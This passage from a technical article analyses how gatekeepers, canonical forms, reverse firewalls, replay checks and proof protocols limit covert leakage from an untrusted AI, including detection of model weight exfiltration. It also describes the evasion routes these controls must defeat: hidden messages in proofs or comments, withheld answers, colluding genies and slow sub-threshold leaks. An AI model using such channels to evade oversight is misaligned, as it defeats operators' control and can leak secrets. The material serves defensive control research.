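The daily totals in the table assume that leakage adds up from one plan to the next. An AI that remembers its earlier plans might seem able to do better, by making each new plan depend on what it has already sent. The chain rule for mutual information rules this out. For n outputs Y₁ to Yₙ,

I(S; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(S; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁).

Each term is the amount of information that one output reveals to an observer who has seen all the earlier ones. Whatever the earlier outputs were, the gate accepts at most Mᵢ distinguishable outputs at step i, so the term is at most log₂ Mᵢ. The total is therefore at most log₂ M₁ + … + log₂ Mₙ. Tailor proves the corresponding result for conversations in which agents adapt each message to the earlier ones.

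Counting whole sequences gives the same answer. With four strategies per plan, 100 plans can form 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ different sequences, which carry at most 200 bits. This is also a count of distinguishable outcomes, so Smith's limit on guessing applies to the whole day's plans as well as to a single plan.

A small allowance per output therefore delays a leak but doesn't prevent it. Seven plans at 2 bits each can carry the four-digit PIN, since 4⁷ = 16,384 and there are only 10,000 possible PINs. A 128-bit encryption key takes 64 such plans, which is less than a day's work, or four plans if all the choices are open.

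The sum is an upper bound, and the real leakage may be far lower. Smith compares a password prompt, which reveals whether a guess is exactly right, with a binary search, which reveals whether the secret is larger than a chosen number. Each yes-or-no answer can carry up to 1 bit, but 20 answers from the password prompt can divide the possible secrets into at most 21 groups, while 20 from the binary search can divide them into as many as 1,048,576.

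Smith saw this as a weakness of the measure, because it gives single tests the same score though they behave very differently in sequence. The ceiling is still the right figure for a gatekeeper, since an untrusted AI may choose the more efficient code.

### Why the accepted set is hard to count

The factory example is easy because somebody has already listed the choices. A real safety specification gives a test that an output must pass, and the number of outputs that pass can be much larger than its writers expect. Suppose the plan format includes a 20-letter comment, whose content the specification does not restrict because comments cannot hurt anyone. The comment adds 94 bits per plan, nearly three times as much as everything else combined. Three more decimal places on the setting would add 10 bits. If the specification allows comments of any length, M has no upper limit, so the bound gives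 no protection.

Even when a specification is tight, the outputs it accepts can be hard to count. Real plans usually require some steps to come before others. If the ten steps form two fixed sequences of five that can interleave freely, there are only 252 valid orders, worth about 8 bits. Under any set of such constraints, a valid order is easy to find by repeatedly choosing a step whose prerequisites are all done, but counting the valid orders is much harder in general. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (Oka, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time for n steps grows roughly as 1.791ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ for the standard method. Even 1.791ⁿ rises from a few hundred for ten steps to about 10²⁵ for a hundred.

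The same gap appears when a plan assigns n jobs to n machines, each of which can do only some of the jobs. A computer can quickly find one complete assignment, if there is one. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the method as part of every introductory algorithms course. The number of complete assignments is a quantity called the permanent. Leslie Valiant proved that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Finding an output that meets a gatekeeper's specification is a problem of this kind.

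In November 2026 Anthropic proved that additions and multiplications alone cannot compute the permanent in a number of operations that grows only polynomially with n. Ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, and nobody yet knows whether they can count such solutions quickly, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

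A bound on leakage does not need an exact count. Because the bound is a logarithm, underestimating M by a factor of two understates the capacity by only one bit. For step orders, *An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (2017) describes how to estimate the count from random samples of valid orders. By its formula, a plan with 100 steps needs about 30 million samples to estimate the count within 10 per cent, with a one-in-a-million risk of a larger error. Adding 0.15 bits to the bound covers the 10 per cent error. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026), which models the recorded actions of AI agents as steps with ordering constraints, also reserves exact counting for small or specially structured cases.

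Other kinds of specification need more general tools. *Projected model counters* take a logical formula and count the different values that chosen variables can have. This method suits a gatekeeper because two solutions that look the same to the observer should count once. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) found that exact projected counters can fail even on trivial examples. Approximate counters are more efficient and come with a stated error margin and probability of staying within it.

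These methods must draw their random samples from the accepted set itself. Running the AI many times and counting the different outputs gives only a lower bound on M, because the AI may hold back some acceptable outputs for later.

An operator who cannot estimate M can still count every output the format allows, including those the safety check would reject. In the factory, the form might have ten slots, each naming one of the ten steps, plus the setting and the strategy. Ignoring the rule that each step appears only once, the form allows 10¹⁰ × 1,000 × 4 combinations, or about 45 bits. This estimate overstates the true capacity by 11 bits per plan, but the operator can calculate the estimate from the form alone.

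## Removing the choice between valid outputs

An operator can try to leave only one acceptable output, instead of counting how many the filter accepts. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Christiano (2010) imagined a hostile genie in a bottle, far cleverer than any human, whose messages all pass through a filter. The bottle's owner might set the filter to block everything except a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Christiano saw that this would not make the genie safe to listen to, because a valid proof can still contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence.

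Sixteen years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found such a proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community and the community behind its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Later that week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, one of about 300,000 lines for human readers and a compact one of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both prove the same results as the original.

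All three proofs pass the checks, although the longest has more than 200 times as many lines as the shortest. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote of the original, in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. If each line of that proof left its author just one free yes-or-no choice, such as which of two names to give a variable, the proof would have room for 17 million bits, or about two megabytes, and would be correct whatever those bits were. Nobody has suggested that anything is hidden in these proofs.

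### A filter that answers yes or no

Christiano's remedy was to hide the proof from the owner. The genie submits the proof to the filter, which reports to the owner only whether it is valid. To stop the genie from signalling through delay, the filter accepts messages only during a fixed period, for example the first ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends.

That one bit would settle the Riemann hypothesis. A gatekeeper can likewise check a certificate and then release only the output. This removes all the freedom to hide a message in the certificate, which may be far longer than the output it supports. Avni and colleagues' design similarly keeps proofs hidden until an audit. But people often need the solution itself, so Christiano used a standard trick for turning many yes-or-no answers into a full solution.

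Each question goes to a new genie. If the filter reports a valid proof, the owner sends the genie home to a world from which it cannot affect ours. Otherwise, the owner destroys it. Christiano assumed that genies want to avoid destruction more than anything else.

Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the shortest valid ones are 0110, 1001 and 1011. The owner asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then 2, then 3, and gets the first "yes" at length 4. The owner then works out the digits from the left by asking whether any proof of this length begins with 0 (yes), 00 (no), 01 (yes), and so on. The result is 0110, the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs that the genies could find. A genie that handed over a proof directly could choose any of the three, and that choice could convey about 1.6 bits. Here the rule determines which proof the owner gets, so an honest genie has no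 choice.

This takes up to two questions per digit, so a proof a trillion digits long could need about two trillion. Christiano also described a shortcut that needs only about 80. It starts with a binary search for the proof's length. Each question halves the range of possible lengths, and 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, so this search takes about 40 questions.

The owner then adds random constraints, each of which rules out half of all possible strings. For example, one might require an even number of 1s among a randomly chosen set of digits. If N proofs have the right length, about N/2ᵏ of them satisfy k constraints. A second binary search of about 40 questions finds the largest k for which a genie can still produce a proof. This k is close to log₂ N, and only one or two proofs are left. If the owner takes extra care to leave only one, they can release the last genie's proof in full, because no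 other message would get through. The result is a random valid proof rather than the alphabetically first one.

### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

A genie cannot give a false "yes", because the filter accepts a "yes" only with a proof, but it can give a false "no" by withholding a proof it has found. The owner cannot distinguish this from a real failure to find one. As one commenter pointed out, every question therefore lets the AI choose one bit. In the small example, a single false "no" to the question about proofs beginning with 0 changes the final answer from 0110 to 1001.

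Christiano had relied on punishment to prevent this. A genie that withholds a proof is destroyed, so withholding one would mean sacrificing itself for a benefit only later genies could enjoy. He thought it would be much easier to build an AI with suitably narrow motives than a friendly one. His example was an AI that wants only for a reward button to be pressed before a punishment button.

Commenters replied that the genies might act as a group, all settling on the first proof that contains a particular message and withholding every earlier proof. They would not need to communicate, since similar systems in similar situations can work out what the others will do. Each might also commit to the plan before knowing whether it would be among those that lose by it. Christiano at first answered that a genie with the right motives gains nothing from the others' success. He later said that the scheme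 "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to remarks by Wei Dai and a commenter called cousin_it. He had also conceded that nobody knew how to prove a theorem of the form "a rational agent will do X", which the argument needs.

If the genies do cooperate, they can steer the search to any valid proof they can find, and the capacity returns to log₂ M bits, where M is the number of such proofs. The shortcut version is more fragile because false answers in its second search lead the owner to use too few constraints, which leaves many proofs at the end. The last genie can then choose any of them and still go home unharmed, because its proof is valid.

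### Answers with no alternative

The scheme fails because a "no" is a claim about every proof the genie might have found. One commenter suggested asking the genie for a solution and a proof that no shorter one exists. Christiano thought this was too much to ask even of a very capable genie, which might prove the Riemann hypothesis without being able to show that its proof was the shortest. The owner could in principle try every shorter string, but another commenter put the practical limit at around 2⁷⁰ strings.

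Provable uniqueness is the first method on a list that Dalrymple gave in a 2024 LessWrong discussion of *proveably safe self driving cars*, a post which proposed using simple verified code as a gate to restrict what a driving AI can do. One commenter raised steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one. A reply argued that if outsiders can detect and interpret hidden messages, the gate should be able to detect them too. That is not true if the sender and receiver share a key that the gate lacks. Dalrymple instead asked how much choice the AI has, starting with provable uniqueness, which leaves it none.

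Let φ(x, y) mean that output y meets the specification for public input x. The gate then needs a proof of two things:

φ(x, y), and φ(x, y′) ⟹ y′ = y for every y′.

Gatekeepers already check that an output meets the specification. Removing the AI's choice also requires showing that no other output does, and nobody knows how to provide short proofs of this for every specification. For some tasks, though, a theorem guarantees it. For example, an AI asked to factor 8,051 could send one bit by choosing whether to write 83 or 97 first. If the format requires prime factors in ascending order, only "83, 97" will pass. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list, so the AI does the hard work of finding the factors but has no choice about the answer.

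The gate can sometimes use brute force to check that the AI submitted the only output the specification allows. In the factory example, the specification could require the lowest safe machine setting. If the AI submits setting 412, the gate tests the 411 lower settings and rejects the plan if any is safe. Some optimisation problems, including linear programs, have efficient certificates that no solution is better than the one submitted. The specification then needs a rule for choosing between equally good solutions.

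If only one output is valid, the AI has no choice over the content of an accepted answer, though it can still signal by causing a refusal. The answer can also still be harmful. Christiano worried about problems for which nearly any solution would be a disaster, for instance if almost all cancer cures also wiped out humanity.

### Unique signatures

Cryptographers have studied the same problem in software that an attacker has secretly replaced. In an algorithm-substitution attack, the replacement produces ciphertexts that look normal to users but reveal their messages to the attacker. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, summed up their findings as "the danger of choice". They found that encryption schemes that use fresh random numbers and keep no state are open to attack, while deterministic schemes that keep state are not.

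That result assumes that the replaced program's ciphertexts always decrypt correctly. If the program can fail on rare inputs that the attacker has chosen, even a deterministic scheme can leak. A gatekeeper that tests every output nearly satisfies the assumption, because it blocks the failures and leaves only the refusals as a signal.

A gate that checks only whether a digital signature is valid can still let hidden information through. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. In many schemes the signer mixes in a random number, and any choice of that number gives a valid signature, so a corrupt signer can pick the number to convey information. Telling the signer to compute the number by a fixed rule does not help, because people who see only the signature cannot tell whether the signer obeyed.

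A unique signature scheme has exactly one valid signature for each message and public key. In the basic form of RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, the signature is a number s between 0 and N − 1 such that

sᵉ mod N = h,

where N and e make up the public key, h is a number computed from the message, and mod N means the remainder after dividing by N. With the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and h = 2, only s = 29 passes, since 29³ = 24,389 = 739 × 33 + 2. The signer needs the secret key to find 29 efficiently when the numbers are large, but has no alternative to offer.

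With unique signatures, the acceptance test itself rules out alternatives, because only one signature is valid for a given document and key. The test must do this when the gate is designed without any assumptions about the AI. An untrusted program that generates the key can still encode a message in it, and the program may also be able to choose which documents to sign.

Cryptographers have other defences. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures without Random Oracles* (Bemmann, Berndt and Chen, 2023) proves that a classical signature construction by Naor and Yung can resist subversion when built from components, such as pseudo-random functions, that resist it themselves. Cryptographers can redesign a scheme until it has the property they need, but someone who wants a maintenance plan or a piece of software has less freedom to change the task.

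### Sorting into canonical form

The next case on Dalrymple's list is a solution with symmetries, such as a list whose order does not matter. The gate can convert each output into a canonical form, the one fixed representative chosen for all outputs that mean the same. If y ~ y′ says that two outputs are equivalent, the conversion c must satisfy

c(y) ~ y, and c(y) = c(y′) whenever y ~ y′.

An observer who sees only c(y) can learn which group of equivalent outputs the AI chose, but not which member of the group. If the accepted outputs fall into K groups, the capacity drops from log₂ M to log₂ K bits. Sorting the ten steps of the factory plan reduces 14.5 billion possible plans to 4,000, so the capacity falls from 34 bits to 12. Sorting cannot remove the remaining 12 bits, because different settings and strategies affect the machines differently.

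When some steps must come before others, alphabetical order may be unsafe. The gate can instead build the list by repeatedly adding the alphabetically first remaining step whose prerequisites are already in the list. This always gives the same order for the same set of constraints. The gate should put the plan into canonical form before checking it, and then release exactly what it checked, because converting the plan after the check could turn a safe plan into an unsafe one.

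The plans in a group must also be indistinguishable to observers. Two plans may do the same work but draw electricity in different patterns. If an outsider can read the factory's meter, those plans are not equivalent, even if they look the same to the operator.

The checks on the Riemann proof included a conversion of this general kind. The checkers read an inert export of the proof instead of the original source files, in case those files contained malicious code. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly. The match is good evidence that nobody added anything to the file during the conversion, but it does not limit the choices that went into the source.

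IT Home's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes a volunteer project that tried to automatically delete everything the final theorem did not use. This would have cut the code by only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's group removed much more by expanding the definitions into one long argument, simplifying it across the old file boundaries and repackaging it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Most of the excess code therefore came from how the theorem was proved, which no simple sorting rule could standardise.

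Claude wrote the code for the 76,000-line version under the researchers' direction, so for confinement purposes that version is another output that an AI selected, not a canonical form. It may not be the shortest proof either. One outside programmer quoted by IT Home had covered about 70 per cent of the argument in 35,000 lines, using a different company's model.

### Reverse firewalls

The gate can also replace the AI's choice with a random one instead of removing it by sorting. Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed this for cryptography in 2015 and called it a reverse firewall. It cleans the messages sent out by a machine that may be corrupt, whereas an ordinary firewall protects a machine from the outside world.

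Ateniese, Magri and Venturi designed such a firewall for signatures in *Subversion-resilient signature schemes* (2015). It works for schemes in which anyone can turn one valid signature on a message into a fresh random one without the secret key. The firewall uses only public information, so an attacker who reads its memory finds no secrets, but attackers must not be able to alter it.

A clock face illustrates the principle. Suppose a corrupt machine encodes a hidden message by setting the hand to an hour r from 1 to 12. The firewall picks an hour t at random and moves the hand forward by t hours. The hand is now equally likely to point to any hour, whatever r was, so an observer learns nothing about r. Cryptographic schemes that allow this use the same kind of arithmetic with very large numbers, and they keep the altered message valid.

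Whether shuffling or sorting is easier depends on the AI output. If the machine names in a network diagram are arbitrary, replacing them all with random names takes one pass and removes any message in the old names. Choosing standard names that depend only on the pattern of connections can require a much more elaborate algorithm. Sorting is easier for a plan whose steps have prerequisites, because always taking the alphabetically first available step is simple, while choosing uniformly at random from all the valid orders takes more work.

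Sorting is easier to check than shuffling because other people can repeat it and confirm the result. Nobody can tell from a single shuffled plan whether the shuffle was random, so the operator has to trust the firewall's source of random numbers. Like sorting, a reverse firewall removes only choices that don't affect the plan's meaning, so if the AI picks one strategy over another, the firewall has to pass that choice on.

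### Hiding the solution behind questions

Some outputs are difficult to sort or shuffle. Two computer programs can behave identically although their code has little in common, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. For such cases Dalrymple suggested keeping the solution in the box and letting users put questions to it. If the solution is a controller for a power grid, a user might ask only for the next action. The user has to prove that each question q respects the equivalence, which means that

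q(y) = q(y′) whenever y ~ y′.

The question "What should the grid do next?" passes this test if equivalent programs always choose the same action. "How many lines does the program have?" fails because equivalent programs can differ in length. The proof concerns the question rather than any particular solution, so it may be easy even when comparing two solutions is hard, and it doesn't require finding a canonical program.

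This method removes any message in the program's text, including its comments, variable names and code arrangement, but the program's behaviour can still carry a long message. If a controller may face 1,000 different situations and has two safe actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ controllers that behave differently, so a user who could ask about every situation might extract 1,000 bits. The controller's actions can also signal private data that it reads while running. The time it takes to answer can depend on its code, so the box has to control when it releases answers.

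### When different behaviours remain

Dalrymple expected most real problems to have many acceptable solutions that behave differently, so the choice between them could still carry information. His next step was to set a very low upper bound on the capacity of this channel, and he suggested that "maybe 2 bits per day is okay". He was thinking of messages to people, to insecure computer systems and to laboratories that synthesise genetic sequences.

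A single plan from the factory would use up this allowance, even with the steps sorted and the setting fixed, and a 128-bit encryption key would take 64 days to leak. Dalrymple gave no derivation for the figure. The bound caps the total amount of choice without removing any particular choice, and the AI can use what remains in any way.

For cases where this still leaves the AI too much freedom, Dalrymple proposed that it pick its behaviour at random, with probabilities close to an average of all the correct behaviours, using random numbers from a certified outside source. He had in mind generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a kind of neural network that learns to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its assigned score. If all correct solutions have the same score, a perfectly trained network produces each equally often.

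A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the AI departs from this ideal. Let Q(y) be the reference probability of behaviour y, which must not depend on the secret, and Pₛ(y) the AI's probability of choosing y when the secret is s. The divergence is

D(Pₛ‖Q) = Σᵧ Pₛ(y) log₂(Pₛ(y) / Q(y)).

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. Its average over all secrets is at least the mutual information I(S; Y), so an operator who keeps the divergence below ε bits for every secret also keeps the average leakage below ε bits.

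An AI that chooses between outputs A and B, each with a reference probability of one half, has a divergence of 1 bit if it always sends A for one secret and B for the other. If it sends the signalling output only 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.03 bits, which matches the capacity of a one-bit signal misread 40 per cent of the time.

A low average divergence still allows an occasional large leak, which is the weakness Smith identified in Shannon's measure. With 2³⁰ acceptable outputs, an AI could follow the reference probabilities 999 times out of 1,000 and send a 30-bit message the other time. Its divergence would still be at most 0.03 bits. An operator who cares about that risk also has to limit how far any output's probability can rise above its reference probability.

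Dalrymple had not worked out the details. He hoped for either a guaranteed bound on the divergence or an estimate that is probably close to the truth. A commenter in the same thread doubted that the leakage could be brought near zero with a reasonable amount of computation. Such methods usually multiply the running time by something like log(1/ε), where ε is the leakage the operator will tolerate. The commenter guessed that keeping the leakage below about one bit per sentence would be feasible, which still allows about 1,000 bits in 1,000 sentences. If so, the method might rule out a gigabyte leak but not a much smaller one, and Dalrymple's two bits a day would cover about two sentences a day.

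The formula alone does not support such a pessimistic estimate. With logarithms to base 2, log(1/ε) is 1 when ε is half a bit, and only about 10 when ε is a thousandth of a bit. It grows without limit only as ε approaches zero. At a thousandth of a bit per sentence, 1,000 sentences would leak at most one bit on average. Sampling fairly from the accepted set, the work that this factor multiplies, is probably the more serious difficulty. For a specification with complicated constraints, it can be about as hard as estimating how many outputs the specification accepts.

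The operator also has to verify that the AI followed the prescribed probabilities and used the random numbers from the certified source. A single output cannot show this, so the operator has to check the computation that produced it, for instance by replaying that computation with the same random numbers.

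## Checking how an output was produced

When several outputs are valid, the operator can use a random number to select one and demand evidence that the output was selected this way. Suppose the gatekeeper would accept either of two plans, A or B, and a coin toss in front of witnesses decides which one the AI must submit. Anyone who saw the toss can check that the AI submitted the right plan, so the AI cannot choose between them itself.

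More generally, the operator fixes a procedure F and accepts an output y only if

y = F(x, r),

where x is the permitted input and r is a random number. Only one output passes for each pair of x and r. If r is independent of the secret, then y reveals nothing about the secret beyond what x already reveals.

The AI must not be able to influence r. One solution is public randomness: an outside service publishes random numbers at set times, so anyone can later look up which number applied. The operator has to fix x and F before the number appears and allow only one draw, because an AI that could pick from 1,000 draws would regain up to 10 bits of choice.

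The operator can check the equation by repeating the computation and comparing the results (replay), or by asking for a proof that the computation followed the procedure.

### How a seed determines the words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose these are 0.5 for "soon", 0.3 for "today" and 0.2 for "now". One common way to choose a token is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draw a random number u from that range. If u is 0.62, the model writes "today", because "today" covers 0.5 to 0.8. Another way is to add a random offset to each score and take the token with the highest total. With suitably distributed offsets, this gives the same probabilities.

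The random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. So in principle, the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed determine every token.

In practice, two runs with the same seed can differ because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between runs. The underlying research, by the company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the varying batch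 sizes to the changing load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025).

These errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. If rounding moves the boundary between "today" and "now" from 0.8 to 0.7999, the token changes only if u falls between those two values. But one changed token alters the context for every token after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent the same request to a large model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always took the most probable token instead of sampling at random.

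A verifier therefore feeds the model the prompt and the server's reply, instead of generating a second reply to compare with the first. At each position, it works out which token the seed would have selected, given the server's preceding tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. The verifier can process all positions in parallel, so checking a text takes less computing time than generating it.

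### Detecting the theft of a model

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) applied replay to detecting the theft of a model's weights, the valuable learned numbers that define it. An attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies for an accomplice outside to collect.

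The proposed defence logs every input, output and seed, and a separate trusted server replays a random sample of the log. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the log, predict which messages the verifier will check, influence the random numbers or signal through timing.

At each position t, the verifier estimates how likely an honest server with the same seed would be to produce each token, given ordinary rounding noise. The tokens above a threshold form the admissible set Aₜ. Capacities add up over positions, so a reply that stays within these sets can carry at most the sum of log₂ |Aₜ| bits, where |Aₜ| is the number of tokens in the set. Most positions have only one admissible token and add no bits.

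In the tests on Qwen3-30B, the largest model, the likelihood estimate wrongly gave the worst possible score to about one in 1,000 correctly sampled tokens. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model ranked the token before sampling. In the main results, an unlikely token counts as suspicious if it is among roughly the model's top eight, and as dangerous if it ranks lower. The calculation counts each suspicious token as log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

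They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B, the method reduced the information an undetected attacker could extract to less than 0.5 per cent, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. With 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, a one-terabyte model that could have leaked in about a day would take more than 200 days to leak.

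The false-alarm rate for this result is below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, in the paper's abstract, but 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower, in its list of contributions. If 1 per cent of tokens triggered false alarms, an honest 500-token reply would trigger five on average. At the lower rate, only about one such reply in 20 would trigger any.

The verifier saves work by checking a sample. If 1 per cent of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 messages has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that does. Sampling works against a thief who needs months to collect a whole model, because the operator has time to respond.

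A gatekeeper that protects a short secret has less time. Rinberg and colleagues put the capacity of a freely chosen token at about 16 bits. Half a per cent of that is 0.08 bits, or 40 bits in a 500-token reply, so four replies could carry a 128-bit encryption key. The gatekeeper would have to check every reply before releasing it. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option, with the server regenerating any reply that fails.

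They also prove a tighter limit for cases where the outside accomplice does not know the seed. If 2 per cent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in a 500-token reply. The proof requires a long seed, random numbers that depend on the words written so far, and a cap on how many alternatives the attacker can try. It also assumes that near-ties are independent. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties.

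### Telling a leak from rounding noise

Mismatches are common enough in honest replies to make alarms difficult to set. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest replies from four models. Between 0.4 and 1.75 per cent of tokens failed to match, and between 41 and 87 per cent of replies contained at least one mismatch. When they turned the 2025 classification into an alarm that sounds at the first dangerous token, the alarm went off within 250 replies in 98 to 100 per cent of honest streams. Rinberg and colleagues had left each operator to decide how to combine the evidence, and had not proposed this alarm rule.

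The 2026 method combines it by placing a running bet that the server is dishonest. The bank starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the reply is suspicious, meaning that it contains a mismatch a near-tie would not easily explain, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies are suspicious, and λ, chosen using only earlier replies, sets the size of the bet. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious reply multiplies the bank by 5.5 and any other reply halves it. If one honest reply in ten is suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average.

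Jean Ville proved that such a bet has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 times its starting value, which is the point at which the alarm sounds. Allowing another half a per cent for errors in estimating q, the chance that an honest server ever sets off the alarm is at most 1 per cent. In practice the monitor averages seven bets, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch. The guarantee holds only if the server was honest during calibration and the mix of prompts, the model, the hardware and the software have not changed since.

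The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught every leak from servers that had no access to the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, but missed some slow leaks from servers that had access. On Qwen3-30B, it missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token throughout 250 replies. Over about 70,000 tokens, that leak came to roughly 2,100 bits, enough for sixteen 128-bit keys. Stealing the model at that rate would take an impractically long time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that replay can limit this channel but not remove it, and that small secrets can still leak.

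Reducing the noise would help a gatekeeper more than a better detector would. Karvonen and colleagues report that arithmetic routines that give the same result at any batch size make exact replay possible if the hardware and software stay fixed. SGLang, a program for running language models, has a deterministic mode based on this work. The gate can then reject any mismatch, since each position has only one admissible token. Where some noise remains, Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server settle near-ties by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, which gives single words a canonical form.

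### Proofs about the computation

Replay requires a trusted machine with its own copy of the weights. A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it, but such proofs have been slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take about 15 days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only sampled layers of the computation and covers models from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters. TrueOpen, its developers' company, plans to use the method in an open network for running models.

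Tailor designed a protocol called CLBC for conversations between AI agents. Each message travels in an envelope along with its metadata, any calls to software tools, timing information and, where relevant, actions in the outside world. The verifier puts the envelope into canonical form and runs six checks. The message enters the conversation only if it passes all of them.

| Check | What the verifier requires |
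|---|---|
| Policy | The envelope refers to the agreed version of the rules |
| Seed | The random numbers come from the agreed public schedule |
| Chain | The message continues the recorded conversation without alterations |
| Content | The meaning fits a restricted, coded form |
| Format | Metadata, tool calls and numbers are in their standard form |
| Proof | A proof or equivalent certificate ties these items to this message |

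A fixed program turns the coded content and the public random numbers into the text, so an agent cannot signal by choosing between synonyms. The agent may still have some choice over the coded content itself.

Tailor's main theorem limits the total leakage in terms of that remaining choice. Let S be the secret, T the accepted conversation, A the information the agents may use and R the public randomness. Let Zₜ be the coded content of message t, and Dₜ the operator's declared limit on what message t can leak in other ways. Then

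I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σₜ I(S; Zₜ | A, R, earlier messages) + Σₜ Dₜ.

The proof uses the chain rule to split the leakage into one term per message. Each message is a function of A, R, Zₜ and a remainder that covers timing, tool calls, word fragments and effects on the environment. A function cannot reveal more than its inputs do, so each message leaks at most what Zₜ and the remainder reveal together. The theorem assumes that the remainder reveals no more than Dₜ.

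Suppose the factory's AI still chooses between four strategies, which can carry 2 bits per plan, and the operator declares a total of half a bit per plan for all the residual channels. Under the theorem, the leak is then at most 250 bits over 100 plans. But if the residual channels actually carry 5 bits per plan, the leak could reach 700 bits, and no step of the verification would expose the mistake. The operator has to state an assumption about the residual channels to use the theorem, and somebody still has to test that assumption by other means.

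Public randomness could remove the 2 bits as well. The operator numbers the strategies from 0 to 3, divides the public random number by 4 and uses the remainder to select one. If the AI chooses instead, Tailor's lower bound of about log₂ M bits applies. A random choice does not use the AI's opinion on which strategy is best, which the operator may have wanted. Somebody other than the AI also has to draw up the list, or the AI can signal through the options it includes.

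### What the tests of CLBC measured

The decoder advantage is the margin by which Tailor's decoders beat the best blind guess at the hidden state.

| Test | Decoder advantage |
|---|---|
| Strict tests | 0.0000 |
| Language models: tool use | 0.131 |
| Language models: planning | 0.345 |
| Language models: negotiation | 0.345 |
| Comparison: fixed schema without proofs | 0.000 |
| Comparison: unrestricted messages | 0.315 |

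The strict tests, which used synthetic tasks with deterministic controls, show that the checks work as designed when the rules leave almost no choice. The two language models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model might make better use of the alternatives that planning and negotiation leave open, and Tailor limits its empirical claims to the models tested.

In the comparison, a fixed message schema alone reduced the average decoder advantage to zero, so the experiment does not show that the proofs reduced leakage further. The schema also scored 0.900 for usefulness, compared with 0.705 for unrestricted messages. Tailor argues that the proofs give stronger assurance against agents that adapt to the defence, and tested this with an adversary that Tailor designed. The adversary gained a decoder advantage of 0.05, with a worst-case leakage estimate of 2.585 bits, equivalent to a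 free choice among six options. An adversary designed by someone trying to break the protocol would be a better test.

A turn with a full proof took a median of 27.5 seconds. At that rate, the factory's 100 plans would take 46 minutes a day, which is probably acceptable, but a conversation of 50 messages would take 23 minutes. Tailor also tried proving only about one turn in six. The other turns took about a third of a millisecond each, and the verifier still made its other checks on them. Proving only some turns has the same weakness as sampled replay when the secret is short, because an unproved message may already have leaked it before anyone audits the message.

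### A bias in the weights

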